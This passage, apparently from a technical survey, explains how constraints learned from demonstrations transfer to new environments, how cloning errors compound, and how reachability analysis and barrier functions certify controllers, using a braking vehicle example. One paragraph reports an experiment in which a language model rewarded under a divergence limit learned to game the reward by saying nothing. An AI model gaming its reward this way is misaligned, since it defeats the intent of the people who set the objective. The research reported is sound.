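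The drawback appears when the environment changes. Yue and colleagues illustrate it with two paths to a goal. In the old environment, the first path earns a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, while the second is safe and earns 1. The expert takes the second. To explain that choice, the learner attaches a penalty of 1 + β to the unsafe state, for some positive β. With β = 0.1, the first path is worth 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, less than the second path's 1.

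In the new environment, the rewards shift slightly, to 2.1 for the first path and 0.9 for the second. The same penalty reduces the first path's value to 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the planner now chooses the unsafe path. A hard constraint that forbids the unsafe state would rule out the first path in both environments, regardless of its reward.

Raising the penalty to 100 would restore safety in this example. But the demonstrations show only that the penalty must exceed 1, not how large it must be to outweigh rewards that the experts never encountered.

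For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that any cost function consistent with the expert will keep a new policy from taking certain unsafe actions in the new environment. The guarantee covers only actions that were also unsafe in the old environment and would have earned more reward than the expert's behaviour in both. It doesn't cover reversing into the ditch behind the vehicle, because reversing would not have earned more reward. It also doesn't cover driving on at 10 m/s when the line is 10 m away, because that is safe on the dry road but not on the wet one. The planner in the braking example avoided that mistake because it had the wet deceleration.

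With a soft constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. A policy may visit any state as long as the total discounted cost stays within the limit, and new dynamics can allow it to visit a bad state without exceeding that limit. Yue and colleagues still expect a cost function to transfer better than a penalty, since changes in the reward cannot offset it. They also bound the performance that can be lost when a constraint is transferred. The bound grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics and with the error in the learned costs, but it assumes that the true constraint stays the same.

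They compared the two methods in four gridworlds, small maps in which a policy has to reach a target without entering forbidden cells. In the old environments, a random move replaced the policy's move 5% of the time, and reaching the target earned 1. In the new environments, random moves rose to 10%, and reaching the target earned 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the four maps. The penalty method learned faster in the old environments but produced unsafe policies in the new ones. With explicit costs, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. Multiplying the reward by up to 15 is the kind of change that makes a fixed penalty fail, so explicit costs would probably have a smaller advantage under a milder change.

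### Mixing safe demonstrations

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), does not require the experts' rewards. It requires only safe demonstrations and a list of features that the constraint might depend on. It represents each demonstrator by the expected discounted total of each feature over a run.

Suppose two features describe a driver in traffic, the number of time steps spent above a certain speed and the number spent close to another car. Driver A has totals of (4, 1), driver B has totals of (1, 3), and both are safe. Suppose also that the constraint has the form φ₁·(fast steps) + φ₂·(close steps) ≤ ξ, where the weights and the limit are unknown. A policy with totals halfway between A's and B's, (2.5, 2), has a weighted sum halfway between theirs. Neither of their sums exceeds ξ, so this one can't either. The same argument applies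 to every point on the line between A and B, and it still holds if there are several unknown constraints of this form. With more demonstrators, the set it shows to be safe is the smallest convex shape that contains all their totals.

The set correctly excludes totals of (4, 3). If the true rule is that fast and close steps may add up to at most 5, A and B satisfy it with 5 and 4, but (4, 3) breaks it with 7. The set also excludes totals of (1, 1), which look safer than either driver's, because without further assumptions we can't rule out a constraint that penalises driving too slowly. Lindner and colleagues prove that the demonstrations alone cannot guarantee that any larger set is safe.

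Their published theorem assumes that the dynamics stay the same, but the inequality behind it does not depend on the dynamics. Write f′(π) for the feature totals that policy π produces in the new environment. If f′(π) = λA + (1 − λ)B for some λ between 0 and 1, then its cost there is

φ·f′(π) = λ φ·A + (1 − λ) φ·B ≤ ξ

The safety argument therefore still holds when the dynamics change, provided that the features, weights, limits and discount factor stay the same. The totals for the policy being checked must come from the new environment. In denser traffic, a perfect copy of driver A might produce (4, 4) instead of (4, 1), and A's safety record would then not show that the copy is safe. The features must also capture whatever is dangerous. If cyclists appear and no feature concerns them, the constraint does not cover them. Because the totals are averages over runs, the guarantee is for a soft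 constraint, with the limitations already described.

Sometimes no policy can reach the set. Suppose every policy in the denser traffic spends at least 4 steps close to another car. No point between A and B has more than 3 such steps, so the planner finds no solution. Safe policies may still exist, since totals of (1, 4) would satisfy the rule that the two add up to at most 5, but this cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. With only two demonstrators, the set is a line, and policies under new dynamics will almost always miss it. Lindner and colleagues' implementation therefore allows a small tolerance around such flat sets, which is practical but weakens the exact guarantee.

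If the demonstrators chose the best behaviour available for linear rewards, we can also infer from their choices that some behaviour is unsafe. Driver A preferred (4, 1) to (1, 3). If that preference was strict, A would have liked (5.5, 0) even more, because it lies further in the same direction. A did not choose it, so if a policy could have produced those totals, a constraint must have ruled that policy out. This inference is harder to carry over to new dynamics than the safe set is, because totals of (5.5, 0) may have been physically impossible in the old environment. If they were, A's choice is no evidence about whether they are safe.

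Estimating the totals can take a lot of data. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of runs needed from each demonstrator. With 10 features, 4 constraints, 200 demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 56,000 runs each for an error in the cost of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, but even a small fraction of it would be hard to collect from human drivers.

### Testing transfer

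Lindner and colleagues tested their method, CoCoRL, on 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that a policy could visit only to a limited extent. During learning, 20% of moves were random, but none were in the new environment. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe across 100 random seeds, while methods that learned a reward penalty produced unsafe policies even when the environment stayed the same.

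They also included an ideal form of imitation, which reused the demonstrators' own policies and picked the best one for each new reward. These policies were safe in the original grid and when the goals moved, but they violated the constraints without the random moves. Removing the randomness changed how often a policy reached each cell, and the constraints limited those visit counts.

In a driving simulator, the policies had to cross a four-way intersection without crashing, leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other vehicles. One test used demonstrations of left and right turns, then required the policies to drive straight ahead. Another used demonstrations among very defensive drivers, then replaced those drivers with very aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both tests, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned a high reward. Imitation had no demonstrations of driving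 straight to copy, and it became unsafe among the aggressive drivers. Policies with learned penalties usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances, especially when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think the penalty was no longer the right size, which is consistent with the two-path example.

CoCoRL's safety in the simulator came partly from a default controller that waited before the intersection and earned no reward. The vehicle used this controller when the optimiser found no policy in the safe set. Every policy the optimiser did find in the set turned out to be safe. Waiting was safe at this intersection, but a fallback needs to be checked separately in each new environment.

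Malik and colleagues reported in 2021 that constraints learned from one simulated agent could transfer to agents with different bodies or rewards. But when Yue and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they found that most studies still applied the learned constraint in the environment it came from. They describe one exception, a 2024 method by Xu and Liu that learns a policy that should remain safe across a predefined, bounded set of dynamics. As in the robust constrained Markov decision process, any claim of safety covers only the dynamics in that set.

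### Learning without unsafe data

In the standard loop, the learner discovers what the experts avoided by training policies that may do those things, and running these policies on a real vehicle could be dangerous. Methods that work from stored data don't require new runs, but they often need a dataset that already includes violations.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, run the unsafe trials in a learned model rather than in the real environment. Their method first learns from the experts' runs how states change in response to actions. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, alters the actions at random and predicts the result over 24 steps. If the altered version earns more reward than the expert's, including an estimate of later reward, the method treats it as a likely violation.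 This inference is valid if the expert made the best safe choice and the predictions are exact, because any version that earns more reward must then be unsafe.

A second source of information is constrained optimisation theory. Any small change that would improve on the best safe action must violate a constraint, and the method uses this to help place the boundary near the experts' runs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated walking and running tasks with hidden constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the altered runs that the method selected contained a violation, but the violation often came late. In the HalfCheetah task, where the constraint limits how far back the body may move, none of the selected runs violated it at the first step, but 83% did at the last. Training raises the average cost over the whole run, so it probably also marks states that only lead towards a violation,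 which would push the learned constraint towards something like a tube.

The table shows how much the learned constraint depends on the evidence used. It compares the share of state transitions in a separate dataset allowed by the true constraint and by three versions of the learned one. The last column gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 with a violation when Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with the full method.

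| Task and hidden constraint | Truly allowed | Altered runs only | Optimality only | Full method | Violating steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% | 74.3 |

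The learner forbade everything when it used only the altered runs, and it allowed too much in four of the five tasks when it used only the optimality conditions. The full method allowed less than the true constraint in every task, but this does not guarantee safety, because it can forbid safe states while allowing unsafe ones. In the Hopper task, its score ranked an unsafe state as riskier than a safe one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

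The policies violated the constraint 35% to 97% less often than those from ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from stored data. The Walker still exceeded its speed limit in about 7% of steps. Both methods also trained their final policies on a dataset that may contain violations, but the new method did not use this dataset to learn the constraint.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps a good deal. In another test, the learner was given the rule that the body had to stay in front of some position, and had only to estimate that position from one expert run. The true value was −3. The method of Zhang and colleagues estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for the Ant. The Ant estimate would forbid almost a metre of safe positions, if the units are metres. ICSDICE, which also had the additional data, estimated −3.99 for the Ant. This error is about the same size but more dangerous,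 because a policy could go well past the true limit and still pass a check against the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under some regularity conditions, small errors in the learned dynamics cause roughly proportional errors in this kind of estimate. The result concerns errors in modelling the experts' environment, and they ran all their tests in that environment, so the tests do not show how the learned constraints would perform after a change. Reusing a constraint would still require knowing the new dynamics, as it did for the vehicle on the wet road. However, keeping the constraint separate from the policy makes it easier to replace, and some safety filters accept a new constraint while the system is running.

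## How small copying errors grow into violations

Most policies learned from demonstrations contain no explicit constraint. They stay safe by copying the experts, so their safety depends on how accurately they copy and what happens after an error.

A policy's own errors can take it into states that the demonstrations do not cover, even when the environment stays the same. For example, if every expert drives along the centre of a lane, no demonstration shows how to return there from half a metre to the left.

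Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a surgical robot that had to follow a line drawn on gauze. The tool never left the line in their roughly 50 demonstrations, so the data contained no corrections. When a moving platform shook the gauze, the tool strayed more than 4 mm from the line in 76% of runs. The platform caused the first deviation here, but a small error by the policy could have caused one too.

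### Counting wrong actions

The classical bound comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). It suits a policy that chooses from a short list of actions, such as left, right and straight on. Let ε be the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

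J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

where π̂ is the learned policy, π_E is the expert's policy and J is the expected total cost of a run. The first wrong action can come at any of T steps, and up to T costly steps can follow it, which is where the square comes from. With 200 steps and ε = 0.001, the copy could cost up to 40 more than the expert.

The probability of a violation grows more slowly than the cost. As long as the policy has matched the expert at every step, its run is one that the expert could have produced, and all of those are safe. A violation therefore needs at least one wrong action first:

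P(violation) ≤ Tε = 200 × 0.001 = 20%

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%. This is a worst case for violations, since many wrong actions do no harm. But guaranteeing at most 1 violation in 1,000 runs by this argument alone requires an ε of 5 in a million.

The cost bound is so loose because ε covers only the expert's states, and the policy may behave arbitrarily badly once it leaves them. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects expert labels for the states the policy reaches. In each of many rounds, the learner runs its current policy, the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and the learner adds these labels to the dataset and retrains. If the final policy errs with probability ε on the states it visits, and the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most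 u, the cost gap is at most uTε. With u = 2, the bound falls from 40 to 0.4.

Near a constraint, however, u can be large. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s when it is 6 m from the line will cross it even if it brakes fully on a dry road, whatever action the expert labels as correct. Cao and colleagues add that DAgger requires costly runs on real hardware, that its guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and that a small network may never match the expert.

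With discrete actions, even the dependence on run length can disappear. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits this result to Foster, Block and Misra (2024). The result relies on the log loss, the usual loss for training on text, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's actions a low probability. Minimising this loss limits how much the policy's whole runs differ from the expert's, as well as its single actions. If the policy's distribution over whole runs is within 1% of a safe expert's (in total variation), at most 1% of its runs violate the constraint, however long they are.

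### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle or a brake pressure can take any value in a range, so a copy almost never matches it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that sees n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. The learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but the estimate is still slightly wrong almost everywhere. If every inexact action counts as an error, then ε = 1 and the bound T²ε is useless. The analysis has to measure the size of the errors instead of their frequency.

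Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that look easy to control. If two copies of such a system start in slightly different states, or receive slightly different inputs, the difference between them dies out exponentially. This holds both when the system runs without a controller and when the expert controls it. Even so, they construct a family of tasks in which copying fails badly. A learner with n demonstrations can get its error on the expert's states down to the order of εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. But for any method that returns a simple policy, at least one task in the family has an error during execution of at least

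C · min{ 1.05ᵀ εₙ, 1/(ML²) }

where C is a constant, and L and M limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. A simple policy is one that is smooth, has no memory and adds no randomness that depends on the state. For a run of 200 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 17,000. In one case that the theorem covers, εₙ is proportional to 1/n, so offsetting that factor would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

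The result applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrations, including those that infer a reward or are given the cost. A second theorem bears more directly on violations. The experts' cost is always zero, but the copy's cost exceeds a threshold of the same form with a probability that does not fall as the number of demonstrations grows. Whether this violates the constraint depends on the expert's margin, because the guaranteed growth stops at 1/(ML²).

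The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart, much like the two towns that defeated the verifier earlier. The state has two coordinates. In the part of the state space that matters, the expert's runs stay on the line where the first coordinate, x, is zero, and on that line both systems and both experts behave identically. Away from the line, the learner has to guess how strongly to react to x. Suppose it responds with a correction of a·x. For one convenient choice of constants, each step then multiplies x by

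- 1.2 + a in the first system
- a − 0.95 in the second system

The error dies out in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in either system. Over 200 steps, an error of one micrometre would become almost 2 m if nothing else limited it.

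The error would not grow if the policy did nothing, because both systems settle on their own. But in the first system, settling depends on a link between the two coordinates, and a policy that copies the expert on the demonstrated line cancels that link. The initial error in x comes from another part of the state space, where the learner must estimate a curved function from limited samples.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their construction. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but its error during actual runs rose. Random actions did worse at first but ended up better than plain cloning, because their errors did not accumulate. The construction is deliberately difficult, so the same may not happen on an ordinary robot. But the result shows that a falling validation error, which engineers often use to decide when training has succeeded, is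 not reliable evidence that violations are becoming rarer.

### Chunks, random choices and wider data

This theorem does not apply to a policy that lacks one of the properties that make it simple, such as reacting to every new state. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and executes them all before looking at the state again. In the simulations, plain cloning built up errors quickly, while policies that executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions avoided exponential growth. Within a chunk, the system's own stability shrinks the errors that constant feedback would have amplified.

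*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general guarantee for systems that are stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition, because the policy only chooses target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

Chunking has a drawback when a constraint requires a quick reaction. If each action lasts a tenth of a second, a vehicle at 10 m/s covers 8 m during an eight-action chunk. It has only 7 m left when it should start braking, so a badly timed chunk could make it cross the line.

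Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, can make their randomness depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues explain how this can help when each step multiplies an error by either +ρ or −ρ, but the learner doesn't know which. A policy that picks one of the two corrections at random has a 50% chance of cancelling the error and a 50% chance of doubling its usual growth factor. With ρ = 1.05 and an initial error of 0.001, all but 1 in 1,024 runs have no error left after ten steps. In the rest, the error has grown to about 1.7.

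Suppose the constraint allows an error of up to 1. The random policy violates it in about 1 run in 1,000. The best smooth, deterministic policy that works equally well for both signs lets the error grow by 5% per step, so it stays within the limit for 141 steps and then violates it in every run. The random policy is much better for long runs if the requirement is a limit on the probability of violation, but both policies fail under a hard constraint.

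Another way to avoid exponential error growth is to collect more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region rather than along a thin line, with an error that grows in proportion to the length of the run. Adding random noise while the expert acts is one way to get such data, because the demonstrations then include recoveries from small mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that noise of a fixed size can be enough to prevent exponential growth without querying the expert repeatedly, as DAgger does. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise did about as well as more elaborate interactive methods.

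Noise can make some demonstrations violate the constraint, though. The dry-road experts stop only 0.75 m before the line, so a disturbance that delays their braking by a tenth of a second makes them cross it. Experts who leave a wider margin can tolerate more noise.

Of the remedies listed here, only more varied data can work in general for systems that are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when a method learns only from ordinary expert runs, its error can grow by a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps, up to a fixed cap. This holds even if the policy is random, is non-smooth or has memory. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 reaches the cap in about ten steps. The proof requires a fairly large state space, with at least 48 dimensions for a run of 200 steps. In a one-dimensional unstable system, some special policies avoid the growth.

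### Where the bounds assume the old environment

All of these results compare the copy with the expert in the same environment. In the discrete case, the argument was that a run without wrong actions is one the expert could have produced, and is therefore safe. On the wet road, the 7 m policy makes no wrong actions by the dry-road standard, so ε = 0, but it crosses the line every time. The corresponding bound for a new environment is

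P(violation) ≤ P(the expert would violate there) + Tε′

where ε′ is the policy's error rate on the states the expert would visit in the new environment, compared with what the expert would do there. Neither term can be estimated from the old demonstrations without an assumption about the change. DAgger has the same limitation, because labels collected on a dry road show only how to recover on a dry road.

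With continuous actions, the dynamics enter through stability. Suppose the copy's action differs from the expert's by at most e in every state along an expert's run, and that the copy keeps the system stable. From the definition of stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use, it follows that

distance from the expert's run ≤ C·e/(1 − ρ)

for a run of any length, if both start in the same state. Here ρ, which is less than 1, is the factor by which a disturbance shrinks per step, and C allows for some initial growth. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the copy never gets further than 0.2 from the expert's run, so it keeps any constraint that the expert kept with a margin of more than 0.2.

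But C and ρ depend on both the policy and the dynamics, so they may no longer hold if either changes. In the two-system example, the first expert uses a = −1.2, which removes any error in one step. In the second system, the same rule multiplies the error by −2.15 per step, and a deviation of 1 mm exceeds 2 m after ten steps. A perfect copy of the first expert would fail in the same way. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. A verifier with a model of the new dynamics could likewise check the stability of an already trained policy.

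### Putting the constraint into training

The results so far, like the plain cloning objective, ignore whether an error is towards the constraint or away from it. The racing method of Cao and colleagues builds this difference into the training objective. For a camera image y, a true state x and a learned policy π_θ, it minimises the average of

‖π_θ(y) − π_E(x)‖² − λ log p( f(x, π_θ(y)) is safe )

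The first term is ordinary cloning. In the second, f predicts the next state, p is the estimated probability that the car can continue from there without a violation, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The loss is therefore higher for an error towards the wall than for an equally large error towards the middle of the track.

The learner infers which states are safe from whether each run succeeded. It labels every state in a successful run as safe. It labels states in a failed run as unsafe unless they are close to states that successful runs visited, because the early part of a failed run may have been safe. The method therefore needs failed runs, which it gets by running unfinished policies in the simulator.

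The camera-based policy that completed 50 laps in a row was about 18% slower than the expert, averaging 5.67 seconds per lap compared with 4.81. Its record probably overstates its reliability somewhat, because Cao and colleagues stopped training as soon as a policy completed 50 laps for the second time, and every test started from the same position. The derivation assumes that the training data match the task, so on a slippery track the method would need new estimates of both f and p.

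*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which uses demonstrations to limit a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The learner receives a reward for the task but no information about violations. A classifier estimates how likely each state is to have come from the demonstrations, and the method penalizes the learner in unfamiliar states. It also discourages the learner from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the demonstrated action in a similar state. This is meant to stop the learner from seeking large rewards in states that no demonstrator visited.

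Papadopoulos and Vouros gave each method 40 violation-free human demonstrations per task and tested it on four simulated tasks. In the table, SAC is a standard reinforcement learning method with no constraint, and SAC-GAIL is an imitation method that also learns by interacting with the environment.

| Task | SafeQIL cost | SAC-GAIL cost | SAC cost | SafeQIL reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
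| PointGoal1 | 34.2 | 44.8 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| PointCircle2 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 392.2 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| CarButton1 | 70.1 | 98.2 | 299.3 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| CarPush2 | 57.2 | 88.0 | 245.4 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but the humans' cost was zero on every task. On the two car tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative. Its results varied widely between training runs, and the cost on CarButton1 had a standard deviation of 73. On PointCircle2, a method that infers an explicit constraint reached a cost of 5.5 with almost the same reward as SafeQIL. The limit on action values may not explain much of the improvement, because removing it on PointGoal1 slightly lowered the average cost, to 29.0, though it made the cost less consistent.

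A learner can use examples of bad behaviour directly when they are available. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) combines a large set of runs of mixed safety with a small set of clearly unsafe ones, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. The method learns a cost that is higher for the unsafe runs, then clones the mixed set while penalising actions that lead to high expected cost. It needs no new runs in the environment. However, it limits only an estimated average cost, so the constraint is soft even if the estimate is accurate.

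These three methods change what the policy learns, and the evidence suggests that they make violations rarer in the training environment. None of them guarantees that the trained policy will keep its constraint in a different environment.

### Closeness to the demonstrator as a constraint

When nobody can write down the real constraint, the rule "do only what the demonstrator would do" can replace it. This rule can apply to states or to actions.

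Lee and colleagues fitted a boundary around the states in the demonstrations and let the learned policy act only while the robot was well inside it. Near the boundary, the robot made a small random movement, checked whether it had moved inwards, and then took a small step in the better direction. On the shaking gauze, this method reduced the share of runs that strayed too far, from 76% to 12%, and raised the share completed from 24% to 52%. In the remaining runs, the robot stopped without finishing.

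They also prove that the robot never violates the constraint if the boundary encloses no forbidden state and the state changes by at most a fixed multiple of the size of the action. The proof would also hold for new dynamics that satisfy both conditions. The second condition means that a robot that does nothing stays where it is, which is reasonable for a slow arm but false for a car moving at 10 m/s. It was also false for the shaking gauze, which may be why some violations remained.

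For actions, the usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is the average of log( π(run)/π_ref(run) ) over the policy's runs, where π is the policy and π_ref is a reference policy. If the reference were a demonstrator who never violates the constraint, any finite limit on the divergence would rule out violations, because the divergence would be infinite if the policy had any chance of committing one. In practice, the reference is a learned imitator that gives violations some small probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 per run, a limit of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) on the whole run allows violations in up to 22% of runs, and a limit of 7 nats allows them in every run.

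Cloning alone does not train a policy to use this freedom, but adding a reward may. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) proves that the limit can become very weak in novel situations. The proof is for an idealised imitator that predicts with a mixture of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, giving simpler ones more weight.

Suppose it rains for the first time. The hypothesis "drives carefully on dry roads and races ahead in the rain" fits all the dry-road demonstrations as well as the true hypothesis does. If the mixture gives this hypothesis a weight of w, a policy that follows it diverges from the imitator by at most ln(1/w) over a run of any length, or 6.9 nats for w = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that after an unprecedented event, some policy earns close to the highest possible reward while staying within a divergence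 limit that depends mainly on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, with a limit on its total divergence from the original model. It often learned to say nothing, which an ordinary teacher would rarely do. They acknowledge that the systems they could test were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, so the experiment makes it plausible that the theorem is relevant but does not confirm it.

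A policy that closely matches the experts can also break a strict limit. The 7 m policy has zero divergence from the dry-road experts' rule and still fails on the wet road. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious principle, "don't do anything I mightn't do", which allows an action only if every plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator allows it. When the hypotheses disagree, the policy asks the demonstrator for help. That could work at the first sign of rain, but a vehicle 7 m from the line has no time to wait for an answer.

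## Proving the constraint holds over a range of environments

A proof can cover roads no expert drove on, because it works from a model of the road rather than from recorded runs. It needs a model of the dynamics with bounded error, and a bound on the actions the policy can choose in each region of states. It must then show that no combination of dynamics and actions within these bounds leads into the failure set. For the braking vehicle, the model might be that full braking gives a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², and the bound on the policy might be that it always brakes fully when the vehicle is within 7 m of the line.

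Checking the bound on the policy network alone is called open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification also includes the physics. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that open-loop verification alone cannot justify a claim of safety. For example, braking fully at 7 m is enough only at some speeds and on some roads.

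### The braking policy over a range of roads

The earlier stopping condition, v²/(2a) ≤ 7, is hardest to meet when a is smallest. So the 7 m policy is safe for every a of at least 4 m/s² if v²/8 ≤ 7, which means speeds up to about 7.5 m/s. The proof covers infinitely many roads, including those where the grip changes along the way, as long as a never falls below 4 m/s².

The proof doesn't cover the 10 m/s at which the experts drove, so extending it to more roads has reduced the range of speeds it covers. If the range of roads went down to 2 m/s², the speed limit would be 5.3 m/s.

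The argument also assumes that the policy reacts the moment the vehicle is 7 m from the line. If the policy chooses an action ten times a second, the vehicle may coast for up to 0.1 s past that point, and the condition becomes v²/8 + 0.1v ≤ 7. This lowers the highest provable speed from 7.48 to 7.09 m/s. A proof that ignored the delay would cover 7.4 m/s, a speed at which the vehicle could overshoot the line by almost 0.6 m. Even on the dry road alone, the delay lowers the highest provable speed to 9.8 m/s, slightly below the experts' speed.

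### Propagating a set of states

Most systems have no stopping-distance formula, so engineers use reachability analysis. They start with a set that contains every possible initial state and bound the actions the network can choose anywhere in it. They then apply every allowed version of the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state. They repeat this for each step and check whether any set overlaps the failure set.

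Suppose the vehicle is 7 m from the line and travelling at between 7.0 and 7.2 m/s. It brakes fully from that point, and the road gives a deceleration of between 4 and 8 m/s². In half-second steps, the calculation goes as follows:

| Time | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the line (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.0 to 7.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 s | 3.0 to 5.2 | 3.9 to 4.5 |
| 1.0 s | 0 to 3.2 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| 1.5 s | 0 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 3.9 |
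| 2.0 s | 0 | 0.5 to 3.9 |

The vehicle never reverses, so it is closest to the line at the end of each step. No row includes a distance below zero, which proves that the vehicle stops in time for every combination of these starting speeds and roads. The second row includes some impossible states, such as 5.2 m/s at 4.5 m, but they don't affect the result because the worst case in each row can really happen.

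A cloned network's braking command probably won't be exactly 100%, so the analysis also needs a bound on it. Suppose the tightest available bound is 90% to 100%. The lowest possible deceleration is then 3.6 m/s², at which the vehicle needs 7.2 m to stop from 7.2 m/s, so the proof fails. Because the bound may be loose, this can happen even if the real network always brakes fully, so the failure is not evidence that the policy is unsafe.

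### Why the sets grow

Bounds on a network become looser with each layer. A neuron that computes max(0, 2x − y) from inputs between 0 and 1 has an output between 0 and 2. If the next layer subtracts one such neuron's output from another's, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2, even if the two outputs are always equal.

The same thing happens between the network and the dynamics. Suppose the state x changes to x − u at each step, and the policy chooses u = 0.5x. Every step halves x, so a starting range of ±1 shrinks to about ±0.001 after ten steps. But a verifier that uses only the bounds on u, −0.5 and 0.5 at the first step, has to allow for x = 1 together with u = −0.5, so its computed range grows to ±1.5 after one step and about ±58 after ten.

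One remedy is to bound the action by a function of the state. If the verifier can show that u is always within 0.05 of 0.5x, the range shrinks to ±0.55, then to ±0.325, and eventually settles near ±0.1. Another is to divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but ten slices per dimension make 100 pieces for a system with two state variables and a million for one with six.

These difficulties limit the size of the networks that engineers can verify. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that early attempts to connect network bounds to existing reachability tools often had large over-approximation errors. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for this kind of analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons, and describes direct verification of generative planners with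 millions of neurons as intractable. In its solution, the large planner proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it. The certificate then depends on the small controller's behaviour, so the large network does not need to be verified.

Newer methods aim to verify larger networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that analysing the network and the dynamics separately allows larger networks, but the verifier must then combine two kinds of approximation. Encoding the network and dynamics together in one mixed-integer optimisation problem avoids this, but does not scale to large networks. The paper therefore seeks to use the fast methods of open-loop verification in closed-loop analysis.

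Engineers can also choose a policy that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells, which avoids much of the work of bounding a network over continuous regions. These controllers are also exact Boolean circuits, so when a reachability proof fails, engineers can patch the part of the circuit responsible. Such controllers have matched the performance of ordinary networks on demanding tasks such as Humanoid, a simulated walking task, but this does not show that the Humanoid controller has been verified.

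### Barrier functions

Reachability analysis follows the system step by step, so the work grows with the length of the run. A barrier function can cover runs of any length with a single condition. It assigns a number h(x) to each state x, and the states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the region to be certified, which must lie outside the failure set. For a policy π and dynamics f, the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α(h(x))

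The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the region, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. If the condition holds throughout the region, a system that starts inside never leaves it.

For the braking vehicle at distance d from the line, a suitable function is h = d − v²/8, the distance that would remain after full braking on the worst road. During full braking, h changes at rate v(a/4 − 1), which is never negative when a ≥ 4. While the vehicle coasts, h falls at rate v. With α(h) = k·h, the condition for coasting is d ≥ v²/8 + v/k. The policy coasts until d = 7, so the tightest requirement is v²/8 + v/k ≤ 7.

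The highest speed the proof covers now depends on k, which the engineer chooses. With k = 1 per second, the limit is only 4.5 m/s. With k = 10 it is 7.1 m/s, and with k = 100 it is 7.4 m/s. The vehicle and the policy are the same in each case, so a poor choice of k can make a safe policy look impossible to certify.

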